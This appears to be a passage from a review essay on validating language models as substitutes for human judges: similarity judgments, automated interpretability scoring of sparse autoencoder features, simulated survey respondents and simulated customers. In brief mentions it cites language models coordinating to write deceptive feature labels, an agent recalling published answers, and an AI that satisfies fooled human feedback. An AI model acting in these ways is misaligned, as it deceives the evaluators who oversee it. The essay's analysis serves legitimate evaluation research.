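| Boundary: two from one category, one from another | 70.37–93.67% | up to 93.24% | 89.21% |

The largest gains were on coarse distinctions. Before training, one model placed lizards near plants and fruit of similar colour and texture, but afterwards it placed lizards closer to other animals.

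On coarse triplets every student scored above the human reliability figure, but the two numbers measure different things, so this doesn't show that the models are more human than people. Muttenthaler and colleagues scored each model against the majority answer of the five participants. For human reliability, they compared each participant's answer with the majority of the other four. A model can score higher than the human figure by giving the most popular answer every time, because individual people sometimes give unusual answers.

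If 70% of people choose the lizard on a triplet and 30% choose the fern, a model that always chooses the lizard will match the majority of five random people 84% of the time. One random person will match the majority of four others only 61% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. The model has learned the popular answer, and the difference comes entirely from the scoring. A score of 68.56% may therefore leave considerable room for improvement. The 66.67% ceiling on THINGS is a real limit because the model has to predict individuals' answers there.

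Two other results are more persuasive than the comparison with human reliability. First, the students became less certain on triplets that people took longer to answer. On coarse triplets, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and human response time rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5, although neither the teacher nor the students were trained on response times. Second, when an AligNet model and an unaligned one disagreed, every participant agreed more often with the AligNet model. Testing disagreements uses participants' time efficiently, because a triplet on which both models give the same answer cannot favour either.

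### Feature lists written by a model

Psychologists also study concepts by asking people to list the features of things, such as that a tortoise has a shell, moves slowly and lays eggs. They publish the combined lists as norms, which other researchers use as a record of what people associate with each word. A model can write such lists in minutes. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) cites several early attempts, including one by Hansen and Hebart in 2022 that used GPT-3. Such a list is ordinary data when it is used to describe the model. The evidence would become circular if somebody published the list as a norm and a later study scored another language model against it.

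Suresh and colleagues' own experiment suggests what such a norm might contain. For the human norms they used, 1,003 Belgian students listed features in Dutch, and four other people checked whether each feature was true of each object. In the model version, GPT-3 both listed the features of 30 tools and reptiles and did the checking. Its first lists linked 786 of the 17,400 possible pairs of object and feature, and the check raised this to 7,845, or 45%. This method suited a study of GPT-3, but a norm made this way would contain thousands of claims supported only by the model's own answers.

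The lists were still useful for approximating human maps of the 30 objects. A map the researchers built from them accounted for 89% of the variation in distances on the map from human feature lists, and between 78% and 89% on maps from two other human tasks. Much of that success may come from separating tools from reptiles, which is not hard.

The study mainly tested whether concepts keep the same structure when the task changes. People in Belgium had listed features, and people in the United States had judged triplets and rated pairs of objects from 1 to 7. Despite the differences in language and task, the three similarity maps built from their responses accounted for 72% to 96% of the variation in one another. GPT-3's maps from feature lists and triplets agreed at 72%, the same level as the least similar pair of human maps. But its pair ratings would have been a poor record of human concepts.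 They accounted for 51% of the variation in human pair ratings, only 14% in human triplet judgments, and less than half in GPT-3's other two maps.

GPT-3 is long out of date, so these figures are little evidence about current models. But a model validated as a substitute for human judges on triplet comparisons may fail as one on similarity ratings.

Using a model's ratings as the reference can also hide whole classes of error. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's ratings. The models matched people's ratings well on features unrelated to the senses or bodily movement, but poorly on features related to them. If the reference ratings had come from a text-only model, the comparison would probably have missed this weakness.

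### Which models match the human map

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) is a later, much broader study by some of the same researchers. It collected 35,000 triplet judgments about 128 THINGS objects from each of 77 open models and compared the resulting maps with the human map of Hebart and colleagues, so people remained the reference for every model.

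Instruction tuning, the finetuning on requests and answers that follows pretraining, was the strongest predictor of a good match with people. The result held when the researchers repeated the study with 213 emotion words. Tuned models may simply be better at doing the task as asked, since the match with people also correlated at 0.68 with scores on a test of following instructions. Larger models did better too, but size mattered little once the researchers controlled for other features such as the width of the network. These findings are all correlational, so they do not establish what causes a better match.

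General ability did not reliably predict how well a model matched the human map. GPT-5.4 scored 90.9 on BigBenchHard, a difficult reasoning test, yet several open models with much lower scores matched the map better. FastText, an older method that is tiny compared with a language model, also came surprisingly close. It gives each word a single fixed position based on the words that appear near it. So a good part of the human map can be recovered from patterns of word use in text that people wrote.

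### Convergence and the natural abstraction hypothesis

Some alignment researchers hope that models resemble people for a deeper reason. The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by John Wentworth, holds that very different minds will form many of the same concepts because the structure of the world makes those concepts useful. To predict where a ball will land, you need its position and velocity, and can ignore the motion of its molecules. Any system that learns to make this prediction should find the same summary of the ball's state. If "tree", "person" and perhaps the things people value are summaries of this kind, an advanced AI would have concepts that people could recognise, and researchers could more easily specify what they want from it.

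Studies of concepts appear to support using models' similarity judgments as evidence about human concepts. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites Du and colleagues' results as part of a wider convergence between models, human judgments and brain activity. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 67 open language models and found that those best at naming an object from its description also arranged objects most similarly to one another. LLaMA3-70B's arrangement predicted 52.4% of human choices on THINGS triplets, against 43.5% for FastText. Its score is a little over halfway from chance to the noise ceiling, although the model had only text and people made their choices from pictures.

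But if models pick up human concepts by learning to predict human writing, they will resemble people and one another whether or not the world favours those concepts. Both explanations make convergence likely, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1. Agreement among stronger models does not help much either, because they also share more mistakes. AligNet shows directly that a common source can produce convergence. Its student models represented the same photographs quite differently at first, but became much more alike after learning from one teacher.

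The same difficulty affects a result in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025). GPT-4's similarity judgments for colours and consonants reproduce the human pattern, although the model has never seen a colour or heard a sound. The simpler explanation is that people who can see described colours in writing and the model learned from those descriptions, but text and eyesight could also lead to the same structure independently.

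*[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* takes the objection further. Predicting what people write about trees requires information about what people will call a tree, including convincing fakes. Information about what really is a tree is less useful. The two concepts agree on almost every example, so a triplet test can't separate them. They lead to different results when an AI acts on the concept, because an AI that aims at whatever people would call a tree can succeed with papier-mâché. One reply to the essay is that feedback from people in a real environment would tie the concept to the world. Its author answers that the person giving the feedback can be fooled in the same way.

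The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from models that learned without any text. DINOv1, a vision model trained on ImageNet photographs without captions or category labels, matched the majority of people on 62.92% of the fine triplets in Levels before any alignment training. That is close to the human reliability of 65.92%. A classifier with the same architecture, trained on the same photographs with human category labels, scored 46.04%. The lower score isn't surprising, because training a classifier does little to preserve differences within a category. On coarse triplets, the best model without alignment training was DINOv2, which also learned from images alone and scored 57.38%.

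There is also evidence that human concepts are useful to machines. After AligNet training, vision models were better at classifying images from a single example in 32 of 40 comparisons, and they did better on unfamiliar kinds of images. The hypothesis predicts something like this, since natural concepts should help any learner. But people chose the categories in most of those tests, which gives an advantage to a model that groups things as people do. People also took the photographs that DINOv1 learned from, usually centering an object they had a word for. And if the world imposed its categories strongly on every learner, the models would not have grouped lizards with fruit.

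For an assistant that deals with familiar objects, it may not matter why the model's similarity judgments match people's, but the reason matters for concepts that people have not written about. The model has no human writing about those concepts to copy, so only the hypothesis gives a reason to expect agreement.

A fair test would need a learner that depends as little as possible on human descriptions, such as a network that learns to predict the readings of a robot's cameras and touch sensors as it moves around. Researchers would collect new similarity judgments from several human populations and compare them with the similarities the network learns. They would also make the same comparison with an untrained network, to see how much of the resemblance comes from the images alone. The most informative items would be those that people misjudge at first, such as an artificial tree. Researchers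 could give the people and the network the same further evidence, perhaps a year of pictures in which the tree never grows or loses a leaf, and see whether both stop grouping it with real trees.

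## Feature explanations written and scored by language models

The studies of triplets and feature lists inferred a model's concepts from its answers. Interpretability researchers instead look for concepts in the numbers the model computes while processing text. They need descriptions in words to make sense of what they find, and language models increasingly write them. A language model usually grades the descriptions too, and researchers often treat the grade as a measure of how well people could understand the network.

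### From a feature to a score

A network represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number in the list is hard to interpret, because it tends to be high in many unrelated contexts. Researchers therefore train a second, smaller network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the list x as a much longer list f in which almost every entry is zero, and then to reconstruct x from it:

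f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training brings the reconstruction x̂ close to x and penalises non-zero entries in f. Each entry of f is a feature, and it activates on a token when its value is above zero. Ideally each feature corresponds to one recognisable thing. SAEs typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *DECODE*), far too many for people to inspect.

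To describe a feature, researchers run a large amount of text through the network, collect excerpts where the feature activates and mark the activating words. They then ask a model, the explainer, what the marked words have in common. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the words include "round", "circular" and "cylindrical", and the description is that the feature activates on words for round shapes. A model judge then receives the description with some new, unmarked excerpts and predicts which ones activate the feature. Researchers score these predictions against the network's real activations.

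*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes this method in a set of eight tests for comparing SAEs. GPT-4o-mini both writes the explanations and acts as the judge. For each of 1,000 features, it predicts which of 14 shuffled sequences activate the feature: ten random ones, the two with the highest activations, and two more drawn in proportion to how strongly they activate the feature. The score is the accuracy of these predictions. If none of the random sequences activates the feature, a judge that always answers "none" is right on ten of the 14, or 71%, so a score of 80% is only about 9 percentage points better. Changing one prediction moves a feature's score by 7 percentage points.

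This way of scoring is called detection. In another method, fuzzing, the judge sees excerpts with some words marked and decides whether the marked words fit the description. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced both as simpler alternatives to simulation. In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the feature activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

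### Prediction and human understanding

Researchers use the score to support two claims. The first is that the description predicts when the feature activates. Testing this is not circular, even when GPT-4o-mini tests a description it wrote, because the correct answers come from the network under study. If the description is wrong, the judge will pick the wrong sequences.

The second claim is that a person would understand the feature. Karvonen and colleagues present the score as a measure of "human-understandability", so the judge stands in for a person. Real activations can't show whether the judge is a good substitute. It may extract more information from a description than a person would, especially if it wrote the description itself, or it may miss a pattern that people would see. Kim, Lee and colleagues cite an extreme case, in which language models coordinated to produce deceptive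 labels for features.

A feature can also fail to activate on text that fits a concept people understand. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), a model wrote new texts to match features that had already scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, and some of these texts failed to activate the feature. People compared generated texts with real activating examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it.

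A high score also doesn't show that the network learned the concept. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on networks with random parameters and often got scores similar to those for trained networks. Some of the patterns the judge detects may therefore come from the text itself.

### Scoring without the description

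Even the claim about prediction can fail if the format of the test reveals the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The site crops activating excerpts to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the ninth token is almost always marked in these excerpts, while it is almost never marked in the others. A rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating excerpts) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had judged the same excerpts.

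Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the site's software, partly by inference. If the marks in non-activating excerpts had fallen at random positions, the rule would have scored 0.880, which is not clearly better than the models. But a rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on their positions, scored 0.969.

The models were probably not using the ninth-token shortcut, since they were usually right in the few excerpts where it gives the wrong answer. Chen also tested Jev, the decision model from Rao and Callison-Burch's study, on ordinary text cut at random points. For 49 features, Jev's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it had the right descriptions and at 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions among features. Jev also ranked the features similarly on cropped and ordinary text, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The shortcut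 mainly undermines the size of the score, because 0.838 is weaker support for the descriptions when compared with what a rule achieves without them.

SAEBench avoids this shortcut by showing the judge unmarked text. The problem could be worse for judges trained on cropped excerpts. Chen trained a small model on such excerpts without any descriptions, and it reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with descriptions. Chen also found that delphi, a widely used scoring package, had already shown the explainer 10 of the 50 test excerpts for each feature.

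### How much the score depends on the pipeline

The choice of excerpts affects scores even when there is no shortcut. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored up to about 250 features from each of two models and changed one part of the procedure at a time. They measured how well each feature kept its score with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

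A value near 1 means that features keep their scores when the procedure changes, and values below 0.5 count as poor. These are the results for detection, the most stable of the four methods they tested:

| What the researchers changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of excerpts | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Collection of texts | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.75 | 0.85 |
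| Wording of the description | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Most of this variation disappeared in the averages. The mean detection score for Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, but the ten best features in one random draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Some differences between collections may be real, since a feature for computer code would rarely activate on Wikipedia, but scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text. For every method and both models, these choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did.

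A judge could therefore agree perfectly with people on one set of excerpts and still be a poor guide to how understandable a particular feature is. Van der Ben and colleagues used Gemini Flash as the judge throughout, so the high figures when the explainer changed don't show that scores would stay the same with a different model or people as judges.

### Agents that may remember the answer

Some researchers have models run the whole investigation. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that designs its own experiments to explain circuits, groups of components that together perform a task. One circuit helps GPT-2 complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers tested the agent on six tasks that already had published human explanations, and had GPT-5 match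 the agent's explanations to those. The agent appeared competitive with the human experts.

This comparison does have a human reference, but the agent may have seen it before. When the researchers asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it experimental results, it listed components and their published roles. GPT-5 also showed signs of recalling the paper. An agent that remembers a paper can agree with it regardless of what its own experiments show, so agreement is weak evidence that the agent could explain a circuit nobody has studied.

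To see how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy changed little at first but dropped substantially once scrambled results made up more than 70% of the mixture. Memory alone can't explain that drop. The agent could have stayed accurate before then by relying on memory or by recovering the pattern despite the noise.

The human explanations weren't always right either. Earlier researchers had labeled one component a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. In 150 new examples, that token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that correctly rejected the label would get a lower score for disagreeing with the researchers.

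Haklay and colleagues propose a way to test whether the agent grouped components correctly without relying on a published explanation. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the network's output. On four of five tasks, groupings that did better on this test also tended to match the experts' groupings more closely. The test checks the groupings against the network's behaviour, but does not assess how the agent describes them.

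### Consensus among explainers

Kim, Lee and colleagues call the usual procedure a self-referential loop, because models both write and evaluate the explanations with little human oversight. Their system, DECODE, helps experts find faulty explanations in a set covering 16,384 features of the model Gemma-2-9b. Since there are no known correct descriptions to check the explanations against, the system uses agreement among models as a proxy for reliability.

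Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each describe the feature. Software splits the descriptions into phrases, groups those with similar meanings, and calculates a consensus score. A group counts fully if all three models contributed to it, half if two did, and not at all if only one did. For example, if each model writes two phrases, and all three share the first but only two share the second, the score is 0.67 out of 1.

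The researchers took the idea from qualitative research, where several people interpret the same material independently. Models are less independent, because even those from different companies share many errors. Suppose a feature activates on words beginning with "sta", and most of the excerpts happen to mention stations and stadiums. Three models that look for topics before spelling might all describe it as a feature for public buildings. They would agree almost as often when they had missed the pattern as when they had found it, and adding a fourth model with the same habit would not help.

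Low consensus is more informative than high consensus. When three models give unrelated descriptions of a feature, either it has no clear pattern or some of the descriptions are wrong or incomplete, so an expert has a reason to examine it.

Kim, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the models may share biases, and add detection, fuzzing and a third score as a check. Llama judges detection and fuzzing even though it wrote one of the descriptions, but both scores depend on real activations. They can expose a shared mistake if the test includes excerpts that fit one possible description but not another, such as one containing "static". *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes harder excerpts of this kind, in which a similar feature activates but the tested one does not. It also has Qwen and Mistral models test each other's descriptions, which prevents a model from benefiting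 from its own phrasing. No people take part, so this improves only the test of prediction.

Three experts used DECODE, and the researchers compared the results with a reference set of 233 features. The reference set labelled some of these features as having no coherent pattern. Automated scores alone passed 58% of those as well explained, while the experts' sessions correctly identified between 67% and 87% of them as having no coherent pattern. The reference set was not fully independent of models, because one of the researchers consulted Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning before settling the final labels.

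Agreement among the models can also influence the people who check it. One expert read the models' shared description before the excerpts and later reversed three decisions to reject an explanation. Kim, Lee and colleagues attribute this to anchoring and recommend that experts read the excerpts first.

### How far the human checks reach

Karvonen and colleagues cite *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* as evidence that the judge agrees with people. But Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* that the people in that work did not do exactly the same task as the models.

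Paulo and Belrose gave people and models the same task, without feature descriptions. They had to pick the intruder from five excerpts, four of which activated a feature. On 56 features, human accuracy averaged 65%, compared with 20% for guessing. Human accuracy and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85 across features, and people mostly found the features easier than Claude did. This is good evidence that Claude was not relying on patterns too obscure for people. However, the human participants were the researchers themselves, who know what SAE features tend to look like. The raters in *From Input to Output* (2026) were also two of its authors, although they did not see the system's scores or each other's ratings.

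The intruder task also shows why agreement among models should be compared with human results. The accuracies of the four larger models correlated at 0.85 to 0.91 with one another, but at 0.77 to 0.84 with human accuracy. Part of the gap is probably noise, because people answered only 10 to 20 questions per feature and the models answered 100.

Jin and colleagues recruited three people to repeat the whole detection procedure on 30 features. They looked at the marked excerpts, wrote their own descriptions and predicted which of 15 new excerpts would activate each feature. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, compared with about 56% if both had picked a third of the excerpts at random. The resulting scores agreed less closely, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.86 depending on the person. The study supports the claim that people can recognise these features, but because the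 participants used their own descriptions, it doesn't test whether they could use the model's. It is also too small to settle close comparisons, such as the one between the paper's two best types of SAE, which differ by only 0.003 on this score.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared a language model judge with human annotators on a different task. They amplified a feature and recorded the text the network generated. GPT-4o mini then read a description of the feature and chose which of three sets of texts came from amplifying it. To justify using this judge, they had three graduate students do the same task for 100 features. GPT-4o mini passed the alternative annotator test, a statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators, with a p-value of 0.03.

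A random sample of 100 features is enough to estimate a single success rate to within about 10 percentage points. The sample's coverage is a more serious limitation, because all the descriptions came from one method and the features came from only two of the paper's four models. The full study compared several methods on about 12,000 features. If the judge is more accurate with one method's descriptions than another's, the comparison between methods will be biased in a way this check would not reveal. The check also provides no evidence about judges that predict which texts activate a feature, as SAEBench's judge does.

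In a second check, six students rated descriptions of 100 features. Their ratings broadly supported the automated results, but one method did slightly worse than expected at describing a feature's effect on output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that people struggle to notice subtle changes across many texts, and add that the judge had outperformed the students in the first check. This is a reasonable defence of using the judge to identify which texts came from the amplified feature, because that task has a correct answer. But it is a poor defence of using the judge to decide whether people would understand the feature, because a description that only a model can use doesn't help people understand it.

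The direct test of SAEBench's claim about human understanding would be to have people use a model's description to predict which texts activate a feature, and none of these checks did that. With 100 features and 14 sequences per feature, each person would have to make 1,400 yes-or-no judgments. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) reports that, for vision models, choosing the most informative inputs made human evaluation about 30 times cheaper than choosing inputs uniformly at random. The sample should include features with low scores, because researchers would find patterns there that people understand and the judge misses.

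## Simulated participants and simulated users

Researchers can check a model's predictions of which texts activate a feature against the network's actual activations, but they can check its simulation of a survey respondent or customer only against responses from people.

### How a model answers as a particular person

Besides the short demographic prompts described earlier, researchers can give a model detailed material about a real individual. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built a simulation of each person from the interview. They then compared the simulation's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, with the person's own. People do not always give the same answer twice, so the researchers adjusted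 for that:

normalised accuracy = share of answers the simulation matches / share the person repeats two weeks later

If a person repeats 80% of their answers and the simulation matches 68%, the normalised accuracy is 85%, which is the figure the researchers report. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) puts simulations based only on demographics at about 70%, so the interview adds roughly 15 points. This is good evidence that a model can use what someone has already said to predict their answers to new questions. But every simulation needed a real participant, and the result does not cover people who were not interviewed.

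Developers can also train a model on survey results. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents one that runs on a laptop and needs no interviews or individual records. In 400 cases from survey series used in its training, it predicted the direction of a difference between groups correctly 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. On held-out questions from series it was trained on, about 4.5% of its answers would have to move to another option to match the real distribution. Using the national result for every group gives 5.6%, so most of the model's accuracy comes from predicting the national result.

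Given a few examples, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 had lower errors on new questions (3.7% and 3.3%) than the specialised model (4.7%). Their advantage may be real skill, or it may come from published survey results in their training data, which outsiders cannot inspect.

### From a match in one setting to claims about another

Researchers usually want simulations for settings where they have no human data. Validate-then-simulate is meant to justify this use by showing that a model matches human data elsewhere. Hullman and colleagues give the example of researchers who found that models reproduced the main effects of trust games and concluded that models could be used to study human trust more broadly. The developers of Centaur, a model finetuned on psychology experiments, claim that it can simulate behaviour in "any experiment expressible in natural language". Others propose simulating people from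 the past, or experiments that would be unethical to run.

The argument relies on the model's track record. *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research* (Flórez Sánchez, 2025) connects this with the reliabilist view of knowledge discussed earlier. Critics of that view reply that a flawed procedure can also give correct results. A language model could do so if its training data included the study it is supposed to predict.

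Hullman and colleagues therefore set out two conditions for replacing people without any correction, based on work by Ludwig and colleagues. The first is that the model's training data contain none of the scenarios in the population under study. If the training data include material about the scenarios used for validation but not about later ones, the model's accuracy in validation will overstate its accuracy on the later scenarios. Checks for this are rare. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) used its own variant of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants believed they were giving someone electric shocks. A new scenario prevents a model from repeating the original text, but the model can still apply the well-known finding that most people obey.

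The second condition is that the model's errors must not distort the quantity that the researchers want to estimate. High accuracy does not guarantee this. Suppose the question is whether members of one party donate more than members of another. If ε is the simulated donation minus the real one, then

simulated difference = real difference + (average ε in party 1 − average ε in party 2)

If real donations average $22 for one party and $20 for the other, and the model overestimates the first average by a dollar and underestimates the second by a dollar, the simulated difference is $4 instead of $2. The model's average error is still zero if the parties are the same size. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate biased a regression estimate by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

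Researchers can avoid the first condition by narrowing the claim. They can list every variant of a game they care about, varying the number of players and the stakes, and collect human answers for a random sample of the list. The model's accuracy on that sample is then a fair estimate of its accuracy on the full list, even if it has memorised some of the variants. The second condition still applies, and researchers need to correct the simulated results with human data to address it.

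### Simulating published experiments

The largest tests of simulated participants repeat experiments whose human results are known. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) simulated 156 experiments from psychology and management with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. According to Hullman and colleagues, up to 81% of the main effects reappeared with the same direction and statistical significance. But the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

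Together these figures are much less encouraging than the first one alone. If a single model had both rates, a significant simulated result would be about equally likely whether or not people showed a significant effect (a likelihood ratio close to 1). The two maxima may come from different models, and some of the original experiments may have had too few participants to detect real effects. Even so, a researcher who simulates a new experiment and gets a significant result has learned little about whether people would show the effect.

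One likely cause is that simulated answers vary less than people's. Suppose two groups of 100 people differ by 0.2 points in their average rating, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1. The difference is not significant (p is about 0.16). If a model reproduces both averages exactly but its answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, the same difference becomes significant (p is about 0.005). A simulation can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion even when all its averages are correct.

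*AI Forecasting* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues) provides the best evidence in favour of simulation. Across the 70 preregistered experiments mentioned earlier, effects calculated from GPT-4's simulated responses correlated with the real effects at 0.85, which equalled or beat human forecasters. Accuracy remained high for unpublished studies, which could not have been in the training data, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the result as a whole.

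The model overestimated the size of the effects. A correlation cannot show this, because it would be perfect even if every prediction were exactly double the true effect. A team could still use the predicted ranking to choose the best of several messages, but could not rely on the predicted sizes to decide whether a message is worth its cost.

The corresponding correlation for Cui and colleagues' experiments was only about 0.5. Differences in the human data may explain part of the gap. The published version of Hewitt and colleagues' study covers 119,330 participants in nationally representative samples, an average of about 1,700 per experiment. Smaller experiments measure human effects less precisely, which lowers the correlation even for a good model.

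Accuracy also depends on the experiment's topic. The share of main effects that Cui and colleagues reproduced fell from 77% to 42% on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) describes a simulation of 45 media studies with over 19,000 Claude-based personas. It reproduced 76% of main effects but 68% of all effects, so it must have reproduced a smaller share of the more complicated ones. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen reproduced seven of nine experiments on business operations, but nearly every model failed at least one, most often a study of how waiting times affect purchases. A high average is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will predict a new experiment's result, particularly on a sensitive topic.

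Published experiments are also becoming training data. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) synthesised virtual respondents for 63 of the studies in Cui and colleagues' collection and trained a model on them. It kept other studies for evaluation, so its own test need not be circular. But the 63 studies can no longer test that model, or any model trained on its output.

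### A citizens' assembly without citizens

Alignment research has used the same techniques as a source of values. *Utility Engineering* (2025) infers a language model's preferences by asking it to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. It then tries to replace a model's preferences with those of a citizens' assembly, on the grounds that assemblies are designed to reach a balanced and ethically informed consensus.

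No citizens took part. The researchers prepared 12,746 questions from 373 possible outcomes. For each question they drew six profiles from US census data, with details such as age, occupation, income and state, and assigned each profile to the Democrats or the Republicans with equal probability. Llama-3.3-70B then played all six citizens and voted. The target for training was the share of votes for each option:

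p = votes for the first option / 6

The researchers finetuned a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to choose the first option with probability p. On 2,550 questions held out from training, its agreement with the simulated majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

This accuracy shows that the finetuning worked and generalized to new pairs of outcomes, but it doesn't measure agreement with Americans. The stand-in and the tested model belong to the same family, and one learned from the other's output, so they could easily share errors. If the simulated majority matched the human majority on 85% of questions (an invented figure), the formula for yes/no questions would put the original model's match with people between 58% and 88%, and the finetuned model's between 76% and 94%. The training probably helped in that case, but the ranges overlap, so it could have made the match worse.

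The result also suggests that the simulated citizens rarely disagreed much. Each question had its own random panel, and the finetuned model did not know who was on it. If a question divides the simulated population 60 to 40, a panel of six gives the more popular option a majority only 54% of the time, and otherwise ties or favors the other option. Nobody could predict such votes with 90.6% accuracy, so most questions must have been lopsided. Real people would also largely agree on some questions, such as those where one outcome is an asteroid striking the Earth. But simulated answers tend to vary little, so real citizens may well have split more often.

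The prompt also fixed part of the citizens' politics by instructing simulated Democrats not to assume far-left views and simulated Republicans not to assume moderate ones. The researchers assigned parties without regard to the rest of the profile, so the panels did not reflect the real connections between party and age, occupation or state. The paper reports a visible drop in the model's political bias after training, but an even split between the parties could produce that drop whether or not the votes resemble those of real Democrats and Republicans.

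An ordinary poll would answer the first open question. A representative sample of Americans could vote on a few hundred of the test questions, and the researchers could compare the original model, the finetuned model and the simulated assembly with the results. In a real assembly, unlike a poll, members hear evidence and argue with one another before they vote, and some change their minds. The simulation only assigns profiles and collects votes, so it leaves out the deliberation that made an assembly attractive as a source of values. Finetuning on simulated votes may still be useful for developing the method, as long as real votes replace them before anyone presents the preferences as the public's.

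### What a simulated user controls

A simulated survey respondent affects only its own answers, but a simulated user also influences what the assistant does. In τ-bench, the model playing the customer controls when the assistant learns an order number and what happens after the assistant makes a mistake. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.2 as the assistant succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its failure rate was about 40% lower with the most favourable simulator than with people.

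The transcripts suggest why. Short messages made up 29% of those people wrote, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while people often gave a first name and waited for questions. People also complained, and one demanded to know why the assistant couldn't just waive the fees. A simulated customer would more often suggest another approach.

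This difference could undermine a safety test. Suppose a company wants to know whether its assistant will break the refund policy under pressure. If the simulated customers accept the first refusal, an assistant that gives in to angry people will pass. A developer can instruct the simulated customers to be angry, but that does not ensure they apply pressure the way people do. When Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a more realistic prompt for GPT-5-mini, some features of its messages became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

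General ability also did not reliably predict how closely a simulated customer resembled people, except within the GPT series. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, gives a reason to expect this: developers design models to surpass the average person, so there is little basis for assuming that the models behave like one.

Four models finetuned to imitate users or human behaviour produced success rates below the human figure of 63.6%, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following the instructions for their role. But even a simulator that matched the human rate might not be realistic, because it could be too cooperative on some tasks and too confused on others. For this reason, the researchers compare behaviour, outcomes and ratings separately.

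GPT-5.1 also rated the assistant on the same qualities as people did. It rated the assistant's human-likeness higher than people did, by 55% of the scale, but was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete. τ-bench has its own rule for success, which checks the final state of the database. People considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check successful. People are the authority on whether a conversation was pleasant or tiresome, but a customer who cannot see the database may not notice that the assistant cancelled the wrong flight. The database is therefore a better reference than either people or a model for whether the task was completed.

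The human customers were also playing a role, and most were English speakers in the United States. The comparison with people used only one assistant, so it shows that simulators can inflate a success rate, but not whether they rank assistants incorrectly. If every assistant gained 14 points, the ranking would stay the same. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers compare assistants broadly in simulation, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the ranking holds.

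### When a model scores its own survey answers

Survey answers are often numbers, such as ratings from 1 to 5. To get a rating from a simulated respondent, some researchers have a model answer in words and then have the same model, or one from the same family, convert the answer into a number. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Vera Pichardo, 2026) compares this to students grading their own exams and tests a method that separates the two steps.

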